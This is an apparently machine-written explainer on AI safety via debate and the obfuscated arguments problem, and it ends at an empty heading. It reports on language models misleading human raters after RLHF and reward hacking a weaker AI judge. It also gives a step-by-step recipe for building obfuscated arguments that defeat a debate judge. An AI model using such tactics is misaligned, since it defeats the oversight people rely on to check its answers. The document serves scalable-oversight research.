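# The obfuscated arguments problem in AI safety debates, from human experiments to language models

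## How debate is meant to let a weaker judge check a stronger expert

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions their supervisors cannot answer. Two expert systems defend different answers, a less able judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It belongs to the field of scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Debate's best-known difficulty is the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion that both debaters know is flawed, though neither can find the flawed step. How much harm such arguments do depends on what debate is meant to achieve.

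### The supervision problem

Developers commonly train language models by rewarding answers that a judge approves of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judge is a person or a model that predicts what people would approve of. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge is another language model. Either way, the reward depends on how good an answer looks. In *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's work in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist to answer physics questions and setting the pay by how good the answers look to a layperson. This works well enough on easy questions, because the layperson notices mistakes, but on hard ones a lazy, plausible answer earns as much as a correct one.

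Later experiments found the same thing in language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check answers from a model before and after RLHF. The training made the model more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming tasks.

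A weaker AI judge is open to the same exploitation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a smaller model's approval as the reward. Without debate, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to give wrong answers that the judge would accept, a failure known as reward hacking. The researchers could detect this only because they had an answer key, which they did not use in training. The tasks that most need supervision have no answer key, so the rising reward would look like progress.

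### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei sorted tasks by how much a human supervisor can do with them. People can demonstrate some tasks by performing them. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognize a good attempt. For harder tasks, they cannot tell whether a finished answer is right. A second AI system could point out flaws in the answer, but the person may be unable to judge whether those flaws are real, and the criticism might have flaws of its own. Debate lets the two systems keep responding to each other until they reach a point the person can judge.

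In the 2018 game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which agent said the most useful true things. One agent's gain is the other's loss. Both agents can be copies of a single network that learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero learned Go. After training, the system can answer questions without debating.

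Debate relies on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a debater who lies will lose to an honest opponent, so honesty is the best strategy and agents trained to win should learn to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues regarded whether the claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. Their agents may argue for any answer, including the same one, but experimenters usually assign the sides. An honest debater defends the correct answer truthfully, and a dishonest debater defends a wrong answer with whatever arguments will win.

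A code review example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shows how a debate narrows. One AI system submits a large change to a program. A second claims that one function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces through the function to show the value is right. The second disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library of ready-made code, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can now check the version number without reading the rest of the code.

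### Following one path through an argument

An argument tree breaks a claim into subclaims, then breaks those down further until each leaf is small enough for the judge to check. The 2018 paper uses the example of counting prime numbers. A small version covers the numbers from 0 to 7, which include four primes: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose the dishonest debater says there are five.

```
                    0–7: five primes (false)
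                   /                        \
       0–3: two primes                4–7: three primes (false)
        /          \                   /               \
  0–1: none     2–3: two         4–5: one         6–7: two (false)
   /    \        /    \           /    \           /          \
  0      1      2      3         4      5    6: prime (false)   7
```

The dishonest debater has to say how many primes lie in each half, and the judge can check that the two counts add up to five. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong. The honest debater picks the upper half, and the debate continues only on that half. After two more choices, the debate reaches the number 6, which the dishonest debater must call prime, and the judge can see that it is even.

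This works through recursion, where the debate moves to one disputed subclaim and whoever wins there wins the whole debate. If a claim is false and its subclaims would imply it, at least one subclaim is false. A line of false claims therefore always runs from the top of the argument tree to some leaf, and the honest debater only has to follow it. When the honest debater builds the tree from true subclaims, the opponent can challenge any branch and will still reach a true leaf. The honest debater must also be free to dispute whether the subclaims support the conclusion, because they may all be true and still fail to support it.

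Each choice between two branches halves what is left, so ten choices are enough for 1,024 leaves and twenty for more than a million. There are 172 primes between 0 and 1,023. A debater who claims 173 will, ten choices later, be defending something like "1,001 is prime", which is false because 1,001 is 7 times 143. The judge will have checked ten additions and one number instead of 1,024 numbers. The same method works for a long chain of steps. If one debater predicts the state of a simulation after 1,024 steps, the other can ask for the state after 512 and say which half contains the error, though this works only if the simulation involves no chance.

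Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little a judge needs to read. They consider a computation made of logic gates that each combine two bits. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. With 1,024 gates, the judge reads ten bits to learn which gate is in dispute and three more to check it.

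All of this saving goes to the judge. At every fork the honest debater has to know which branch contains the error.

### What the theory promises, and what it assumes

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Its usual standard for a practical method is polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Exponential growth, where each added symbol doubles the work, soon makes a problem impractical to solve. Five classes matter for debate, and each contains those listed above it.

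| Class | Which yes-or-no questions belong to it | What it corresponds to in debate |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can answer them in polynomial time | The judge decides alone |
| NP | Every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time | The judge checks one expert's statement |
| MA | As NP, but the checker may toss coins and has a small chance of error | The limit if the debaters, too, have only polynomial time |
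| PSPACE | A computer can answer them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Debate with unlimited debaters |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof, perhaps exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time | Unlimited debaters plus cross-examination |

The 2018 result is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under whom perfect play gives the right answer. This judge, *H*, stands in for the human. It reads the question *q* and the debate, then answers yes or no. With no debate, *H* can settle the questions in P. If one agent, Alice, can make a statement *x*, the answer is yes when *H*(*q*, *x*) is yes for some *x*, which covers the questions in NP. If a second agent, Bob, can reply with *y*, Alice wins only if she has a statement for which *H* answers yes whatever Bob replies, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further turn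 adds another "there exists" or "for all". By a standard theorem, these formulas cover exactly PSPACE when the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question.

This lets a limited judge settle very hard questions. For example, PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of moves, and a novice who can count the final score can referee such a game. Barnes and Christiano later extended the result to NEXP by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment it made a statement.

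The weak point is the assumption of "perfect play". Irving and colleagues allowed the debaters "arbitrary computational power", and the prime-counting debate shows how much depends on it. To count the primes among all numbers of up to 300 binary digits, a debate needs only 300 choices, and the judge does only 300 additions and tests a single number. But an honest debater must know the true count to say which half of the count is wrong, and the best method the paper cites for finding it takes roughly 2<sup>150</sup> steps, a number with 46 digits. Irving and colleagues ask that the two debaters be about equally strong, so that neither can tell lies the other cannot refute, but this does not help here because both may be unable to find the error.

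They called the complexity results analogies and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes the hope that trained models would represent problems compactly enough to work through arguments far too long to write out. After running debates between people, Barnes and Christiano judged that hope too optimistic. They wrote that if the debaters are themselves limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. Later work disputes the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call "too-strong" in their 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate.

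Two terms from the theory of proofs help describe what goes wrong when the assumption fails. A debate procedure is sound if a dishonest debater cannot gain from a false claim, and complete if an honest debater can win with a true one. In the formal version in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the judge must accept a true claim with probability above one half and a false claim with probability below one half, whatever the dishonest debater does.

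Either property is easy to get alone. For example, a judge who rejects every claim is perfectly sound but useless. Human error makes it harder to have both, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) show in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* for the simpler case of a person questioning a single AI system. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If a person carries out each of ten checks correctly 99% of the time, and one failed check means rejection, their formula guarantees only about a 90% chance that a true claim passes.

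### Creating a weaker judge for an experiment

A test of debate needs debaters with an advantage over the judge, and questions whose answers the experimenters already know. In 2018, Irving and colleagues arranged this in the simplest way, by hiding information from the judge. Their paper described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". They showed two debating programs a handwritten digit, while a third program, the judge, saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. When the six pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In debates, the honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit in advance to one wrong digit, but only 74.4% of the time without that commitment. This was an early sign that a liar who can change the story is much harder to beat.

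This design has an information gap, meaning that the debaters can see or read something the judge cannot. Most early debates between language models had one too, with a hidden text in place of the picture. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, objected that future systems will also differ from people in reasoning and factual knowledge. They added tasks with an ability gap, where the judge sees the same material as the debaters but is worse at the task. The same debate procedure can produce different results under the two designs, because a debater with a hidden text can help the judge just by quoting the right passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that some of the gains in hidden-text experiments may come from finding evidence, without the judge getting any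 better at checking an argument.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer, wrong half the time, and no opponent replies. Consultancy stands in for training on approval alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) used this comparison, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) still uses it, for both human and AI judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) note that forcing the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Some experiments therefore use open consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend, or compare debate with a judge who answers without help.

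## What OpenAI's human debates found and what cross-examination fixed

In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI tried to make debate work with human debaters. Experts stood in for the AI systems, laypeople judged, and the researchers changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win. They came to believe that they had stopped debaters from dodging questions, and that cross-examination had stopped them from shifting the meaning of their words.

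### Physics puzzles and lay judges

The work began in mid-2019 as a conventional experiment. Two debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, would read the transcripts and pick a winner. The team planned to compare the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading one explanation, which might defend the correct answer or a wrong one.

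Barnes and colleagues gave up this plan. The workers rushed, so the team brought in better judges and let them talk to the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on one.

The team then stopped trying to measure small differences and set a standard. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Everyone involved should also feel that the dishonest side was at a basic disadvantage. The researchers could check this standard quickly, which mattered because they expected to redesign the rules many times. They ran some debates, looked for a failure, described it as precisely as they could, changed the rules and tried again. Once a version seemed reliable, they planned to try to break it with harder questions, outside testers and prize money.

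Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team had also tried questions about texts that the judge could not read in full, but preferred physics because it made judges deal with unfamiliar concepts, which created an ability gap between debaters and judges.

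The researchers struggled to find questions that attentive judges often got wrong, debaters reliably got right, and no single decisive argument could settle. A puzzle about a slinky failed because, although videos show what the toy does, neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. Other questions turned out to be ambiguous. While writing the dishonest argument, the researchers noticed that they were making a fairly reasonable case for a different answer.

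In late 2019 the team mostly tested its rules internally. When it recruited judges online in 2020, many were careless, so Barnes and Christiano screened candidates and accepted those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected judges who were careful but knew little physics. They also added a "question-definer", a person who had a judge's level of physics knowledge and did not see the debate, to tell the debaters what a puzzle's wording meant.

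By August 2020, judges had five minutes to decide the final round. That month, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes advertised for people "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. The team offered $30 an hour for the honest role.

The team published its target, its time and character limits, its rules and some sample arguments. It did not publish how many debates it ran, how often judges were right, how often the dishonest side won, or whether any version of the rules reached 90%. In April 2021 Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work. The findings are observations by people who wrote the rules and sometimes argued both sides. They are good evidence that a dishonest tactic exists, but not of how often it would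 succeed.

### Debaters who would not be pinned down

Debate depends on the honest debater being able to steer the discussion to the flaw in the other side's argument, but in free-text debates the opponent could avoid it. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "density varying" meant and adding a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. In many debates, both debaters ended up repeating slightly different versions of their best point.

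Barnes did not think a more attentive judge would solve this. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a layperson can't tell which accusation to pursue. As Barnes pointed out to Filan, the debaters do know, so the rules should use their knowledge to decide where the debate goes.

A dishonest debater could also win by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, then filling in claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack such a breakdown than when they presented their own argument. The team therefore changed the rules so that both sides argued and objected at the same time.

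By February 2020 a round went like this:

1. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters including the position itself.
2. Each debater objects to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters. An objection can target one claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. The debater who receives an objection either concedes it or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
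5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a fixed depth, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

When several objections were available, the team let the dishonest debater choose which to pursue, so that the test would err on the side of being too hard.

Judges assumed, as instructed, that at least one debater never lied or misled. This made their job easier, because clear evidence of a lie settled the debate and they could accept anything both sides agreed on. In real training, both debaters might lie. Barnes and colleagues argued that this would not change which strategy was best, since honesty is still best if it beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. They were less sure that a model could learn to be honest, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a model no credit for lying less than before.

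### One phrase, two meanings

Recursion also made it easier for a debater to leave a term vague and decide what it meant after seeing which step the opponent attacked. The final judgement concerned a small piece of the argument, with little of its context, and 250 characters were rarely enough to define an unfamiliar concept.

In a simple example from the write-up, a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The debater argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but the argument counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the second count is wrong because it should include only 7. Each part of the argument is defensible under one of these meanings, but neither meaning makes the whole argument work. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which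 someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

An honest debater can clear up the word "between" with one question, but the physics debates were harder. In one puzzle, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over.

A floating object displaces its own weight in water. Air weighs almost nothing, so letting it out leaves the displacement practically unchanged, and no water spills. But "the iceberg" can also mean only the ice. Suppose the ice weighs 900 kilograms, so that 900 litres of the iceberg lie below the waterline, and suppose 200 of those litres are air. When the air escapes and water fills the hollow, the ice sinks until 900 litres of ice are under water, up from 700.

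| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 700 litres | 900 litres |
| Air | 200 litres | none |
| Ice and air together | 900 litres | 900 litres |

If the honest debater disputes that displacement increases, the dishonest debater claims to mean the ice alone, which does displace more. If the honest debater disputes that the water spills over, the dishonest debater claims to mean the whole iceberg, whose increased displacement would raise the water level.

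To explain the switch, the honest debater had to describe both uses of the phrase in a few characters, to a judge who was looking at only one of them. Barnes and colleagues found that this sometimes worked, but not reliably. Judges could not simply penalize vagueness, because honest debaters had the same character limit and were vague too. Displacement is a fairly easy idea, and the team expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar ones.

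### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might want to use. Barnes told Filan this was hopeless because nobody can foresee every line of attack. Christiano seems to have mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater that doesn't know what has happened in the debate since.

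This became cross-examination. The system saves a copy of an AI debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no record of anything after the statement, so it has no information about which step is now under attack or which meaning would be convenient. The February 2020 rules allowed 200 characters for a question and 200 for the answer. A debater could ask the same question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to quote. The questioning happened outside the main debate, so the judge had to read only what a debater quoted.

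In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" refers to both the ice and the air or only to the ice. The dishonest debater can respond in two ways.

One option is to give the same answer every time. If the answer is "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the conclusion, because more ice under water does not mean that the iceberg as a whole displaces more. If the answer is "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the earlier step, because the air escapes instead of sinking lower. Either way, the argument now has a single meaning, under which one of its steps is false.

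The other is to answer inconsistently. The copy does not know which meaning will help, so it can only guess. If it picks between two meanings at random, the chance that ten answers all agree is 1 in 512. When they disagree, the honest debater can show the judge two contradictory answers to the same question.

A copy might also refuse to choose, or say that neither meaning is right. The honest debater can rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the refusals. A debater who will not say whether a claim is true should not be able to rely on it later. Barnes and colleagues called their general case for cross-examination "hand-wavy" and thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

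Cross-examination is easy to carry out with language models. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that developers can run several copies of a model, or question the same model after removing the earlier debate messages from its input.

In long arguments, the honest debater also needs to know how the opponent's copies would answer questions that nobody has asked yet. The team relied on both debaters being copies of one model, so each would know whatever the other knew. One reader of the write-up objected that two copies with different jobs would each concentrate on their own side. Someone replied that the debaters could share activations, the intermediate values a network computes, as well as the trained network, but was fairly uncertain about such details.

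Training might also become unstable. A dishonest debater would benefit from being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, but it would still need to agree with its own saved copies. The team compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players. Partners lose unless they make the same move, and they cannot coordinate in secret. The team suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, meaning that at least one side could always gain by changing strategy.

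### Substitutes for copying a person

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team devised two substitutes.

The first was backtracking. Before and during the debate, the two debaters tell each other as much as they can about what they mean. If one later gives a surprising answer about an earlier statement, the debate returns to the point where that statement appeared. The debater commits to the answer, and the opponent may make different choices from there. Once a debate runs to the end with no backtracking, each side has correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use, so the effect is the same as if both had been forced to commit in advance. The method depends on good faith, because a debater who is about to lose could keep sending the debate back.

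The second substitute used teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside, and each debater writes notes, hidden from the judge, on what they mean. Suppose Bob answers a question about one of his early statements, and Alice suspects he used hindsight. Bob's partner reads the debate and notes up to that statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins.

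Barnes and colleagues had not tested this when they proposed it in February 2020. Readers soon pointed out that a blind guess would win half the time, even if a wrong guess lost the debate, so a team that expected to lose before the judge should always issue a challenge. By December, Barnes and Christiano had a simpler version in which the partner reads only as far as the original statement, then answers the questions in the debater's place. This rewards debaters for writing clear notes. They did not report how well it worked.

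There is little evidence that cross-examination helps in practice. The February write-up reports that it seemed to help and looked promising in several examples, but does not compare debates with and without it. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team thought changes to the rules had fixed ambiguity. The iceberg case makes this plausible for a single ambiguous phrase, but the published support is theoretical for arguments in which dozens of vague terms depend on one another.

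### Why the theory improves from PSPACE to NEXP

Without cross-examination, debate can only solve problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This is because the judge can read only a transcript of limited length. Given enough time, a computer with enough memory to hold that transcript could work through every possible debate, one after another, and find out who wins under perfect play, so it could answer any question that debate can.

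In long computations, this limit takes the form of ambiguity. Suppose a computation runs for an exponential number of steps and its memory holds a million bits, but the judge can read only a few thousand. The dishonest debater claims a false final result and describes the memory at the start, middle and end. The honest debater should then say which half contains the error, as in the prime-counting debate, but the dishonest debater can describe a million bits only vaguely. Barnes and colleagues explain that one well-chosen question is enough in the first round, when the start and end are exact and only the middle is vague. In later rounds, the descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague, and each fits an exponential number of exact states. No reasonable number of questions can then show which half is wrong.

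Cross-examination avoids this by letting the honest debater question copies saved at the beginning, asking for, say, bit 4,017 of the memory at step 900. A copy has no information about the later rounds, so its answer can't depend on which half is in dispute. Its answers form a fixed record of the entire computation, although nobody writes that record out. Because the final result is false, at least one step in the record must break the rules. The honest debater keeps choosing the half with the bad step until only that step remains, and it involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits at the last moment, the honest debater asks an early copy for it several times and shows the contradiction.

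A hidden record of this kind can also serve as the exponentially long proof that a problem in NEXP may require. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) ranks several proposals for supervising AI according to the hardest problems they could settle. It places debate with cross-examination above ordinary debate and below only two other proposals, both of which let people handle texts too long to read by passing pointers to them.

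Hubinger's ranking also assumes perfect play. A reader replied that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so a safety argument about perfect play may not apply to the models people train.

Some of the benefit remains when the debaters have limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied this case in 2023 for polynomial-time computations. The judge's work in their procedure grows with the memory the computation uses, but with cross-examination it depends on the length of a single question put to a human and grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. One debater writes out the computation and the other points to a mistake, as in the logic-gate example. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this method "cross-examination", although it involves no questions to saved copies.

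### The remaining rules

By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano had added several smaller rules.

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | Meta-debate: each round also asks which answer the claims support, and debaters can pursue that question like any other |
| "True" and "false" are unclear for some claims | The judge decides which of two answers to a question is better |
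| A dishonest debater keeps returning to the same question | Recursion payments: choosing where the debate goes next costs a small part of a debater's score |
| An overconfident answer usually beats a careful one | Scoring rules: debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, and training maximizes the average score instead of the number of wins |
| The honest debater knows that A or B is false, but not which | Conditioning: each answer takes the opponent's earlier answers as given, so B can be 50% likely alone but impossible if A is true |

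Recursion payments favour a debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is. An honest debater can pay several times to move towards a false claim, then recover the payments by winning. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument can also pay, but will never reach a mistake that lets them recover the payments. The debate ends if neither side is willing to pay, and the system picks one at random if both are. Barnes told Filan that forced draws worried the team as much as dishonest wins, because a procedure that keeps ending in draws is useless.

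The scoring rule matters when even experts are unsure. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever put more probability on the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team instead used the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two debaters gave the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of almost 0.09 points per claim.

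### Why the flaw must be findable

Cross-examination works against an opponent who wants an argument to mean two things, because it forces them to commit to one. The honest debater must then find the false step. This was easy in the iceberg debate, since anyone who understands floating can see which step fails once "displacement" has a fixed meaning.

Another physics question, about how far each of two pipes would squirt water, turned out differently. Barnes played both sides. Barnes was confident that without friction both pipes must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, which holds that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and so would squirt further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong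 but could not say which step was wrong.

Cross-examination could not have helped, because one person was playing both sides and the honest debater already knew what the dishonest debater meant. A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing overall, but debate is supposed to spare lay judges from weighing whole arguments against each other. Under the rules at the time, the judge had to assume an argument was correct if the other debater could not show a flaw in it.

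In February 2020, Barnes and colleagues listed this as an open concern. By December, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a dishonest debater can often create this situation deliberately by using an obfuscated argument.

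## The view that obfuscated arguments set a basic limit on debate

When Barnes and Christiano reported on obfuscated arguments in December 2020, they had no fix and thought the problem might limit debate however good its rules became. They based this view on physics arguments they wrote themselves, a method for producing more, and an example from formal logic that explains why the method works.

### From one stuck debate to a general tactic

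In the Bernoulli debate, the perpetual motion argument and Bernoulli's principle both depend on the assumption that the water loses no energy, so they cannot really contradict each other. The error had to lie in how the dishonest side applied the principle, but knowing that was not enough for Barnes to see where to object.

In February 2020 Barnes and colleagues called this the "long computation problem" and expected dishonest debaters to use it to force draws. They described two abstract versions. In one, the question is whether any string of binary digits passes a certain test. The honest debater has a proof that such a string exists, but the proof does not identify it. The dishonest debater claims that no string passes and splits this into two claims, one about strings starting with 0 and the other about strings starting with 1. At least one of these claims is false, but neither debater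 knows which. If the strings have 20 digits and exactly one passes, an honest debater who picks a half at random at every split will reach it in about one debate in a million.

The other version involves counting. Suppose both debaters know the true total for a large range, can count small ranges exactly, and can only estimate anything in between. The dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high, estimates the count for each half of the range, and adds about 4 to each estimate so that the halves sum to the false total. The honest debater can also only estimate the halves, so neither looks worse. Each further split halves the average error, which is 8/1,024 after ten splits. By the time the debate reaches a range small enough to count, the dishonest debater's figure is usually exactly right.

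Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail where perfect play takes too much computation. Barnes and Christiano said the only new part of their report was the finding that a dishonest debater could often create this situation in ordinary-language debates between people, and that the result was hard to tell from honest play.

### The false argument and its honest twin

Obfuscated arguments are a problem only because some honest arguments look the same to the judge. If every argument that looked this way were false, judges could reject them all. Barnes and Christiano therefore describe a pair of arguments, one honest and one obfuscated, that the judge cannot tell apart.

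| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Both debaters know it is false | Both debaters know it is true |
| Flaws | A few flawed steps make the argument invalid | It has none, but a few would be enough to make it invalid |
| Size | Too large for any simple search to be likely to find a flaw | Too large for a random search to find a flaw if there were one |
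| The opponent's reply | The honest debater says each step has a small chance of being wrong | The dishonest debater says there are enough flaws to sink the argument, but cannot say where |
| What the judge finds on checking one step | It is almost always correct | It is always correct |

In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about whether the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it.

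The problem also requires that the honest debater cannot persuade the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw in the honest argument if there were one. If the judge accepted that, the opponent's failure to name a flaw would count in the argument's favour. The honest debater may be unable to make this claim because it is untrue, because they do not know whether it is true, or because they know it in a way they cannot pass on, such as through intuition built up over many similar problems.

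### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano's recipe works for any answer, true or false:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim has enough content that, if it is false and you may assume it anyway, it helps you defend your answer.
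4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer, then treat each of these claims in the same way.

The second step hides the flaw. When the answer is wrong, the subclaim is false about half the time. Otherwise, the error is in the inference from the subclaim to the answer. The dishonest debater does not know where the error is and does not need to. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false claims to assume, and with enough false assumptions almost any conclusion is easy to defend.

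### One false leaf in 1,024

The logic example follows the recipe exactly. In formal logic, *X* ⇒ *Y* means "if *X* is true, then *Y* is true", and it is false only when *X* is true and *Y* is false.

Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false statement *F*. The debater chooses a statement *A* that, as far as either side can tell, has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims, *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*, which together imply *F*. Because *F* is false, the second claim is true exactly when *A* is false. So one of the two claims must be false, and only someone who knows whether *A* is true can say which.

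To defend *A*, the debater picks another 50% statement, *B*, and claims *B* ⇒ *A* and (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*. These look strange, but they amount to "*A*, or else not *B*" and "*A*, or else *B*". Since *B* must be either true or false, the two together imply *A*. The debater defends *A* ⇒ *F* in the same way with a third statement, *C*. The tree now has four leaves, and one of them is false:

| *A* | The statement that matters next | The false leaf |
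|---|---|---|
| False | *B* is true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| False | *B* is false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
| True | *C* is true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| True | *C* is false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

The pattern continues to any depth. Both claims below a true claim are true, while exactly one of the two claims below a false claim is false, and either is equally likely to be the false one. If the top claim is false, a tree of depth *d* therefore has exactly one false leaf among its 2<sup>*d*</sup> leaves.

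At depth 10, the tree has 1,024 leaves. The honest debater has to guess at each of ten forks and reaches the false leaf only if all ten guesses are right, which has a probability of 1/1,024. Checking 512 leaves chosen at random would still miss the false leaf half the time. The prime-counting tree had the same shape and also led to a false leaf, but the honest debater knew the true count at every fork.

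The honest debater can truthfully say only that any particular leaf is 99.9% likely to be true. This is a weak objection to an opponent who says the leaf is true, because checking the leaf would nearly always show the opponent to be right.

The example shows how to hide an error, but it is not a complete debate. Its leaves are built from statements that neither debater can settle, so a judge could not check them either. A real obfuscated argument would have to continue down to statements a judge can check, with too many of them for the debaters to check them all.

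### A number that nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a published number of 617 digits. Mathematicians know that it is the product of two large primes, but nobody had found those primes when Barnes and Christiano wrote. The debate is about whether the number has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater runs a standard primality test on RSA-2048 and finds that it is not prime. They support the test with a two-step proof that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is reliable. The dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below a number *X* and none above it, choosing *X* so that both claims seem equally likely. At least one claim is false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, they could factor RSA-2048 by repeating the process with different values of *X* to narrow in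 on a factor.

The dishonest debater can then copy the honest debater's reply, saying that one of the two steps in the proof must be wrong but that they do not know which. As the debate continues, one side always says a statement is true and the other says it is probably true but has a small chance of being false.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would be a real problem for debate. Finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, and the honest debater could probably explain this to a judge. The judge could then treat the opponent's failure to find a mistake as good evidence that the proof has none, and give very little weight to the honest debater's failure to find a factor. One reader asked why the judge could not just check every step of the honest argument, which seems a fair question for this proof. Barnes made a similar point to Filan,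 saying the proof would not be very long.

The example does show that a debater can produce an obfuscated argument with little computation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on doubly-efficient debate, splits the possible factors into many intervals instead of two. The dishonest debater writes "no factor here" beside each interval. At most two of these entries are wrong, but the opponent has to check them all.

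### The physics trees

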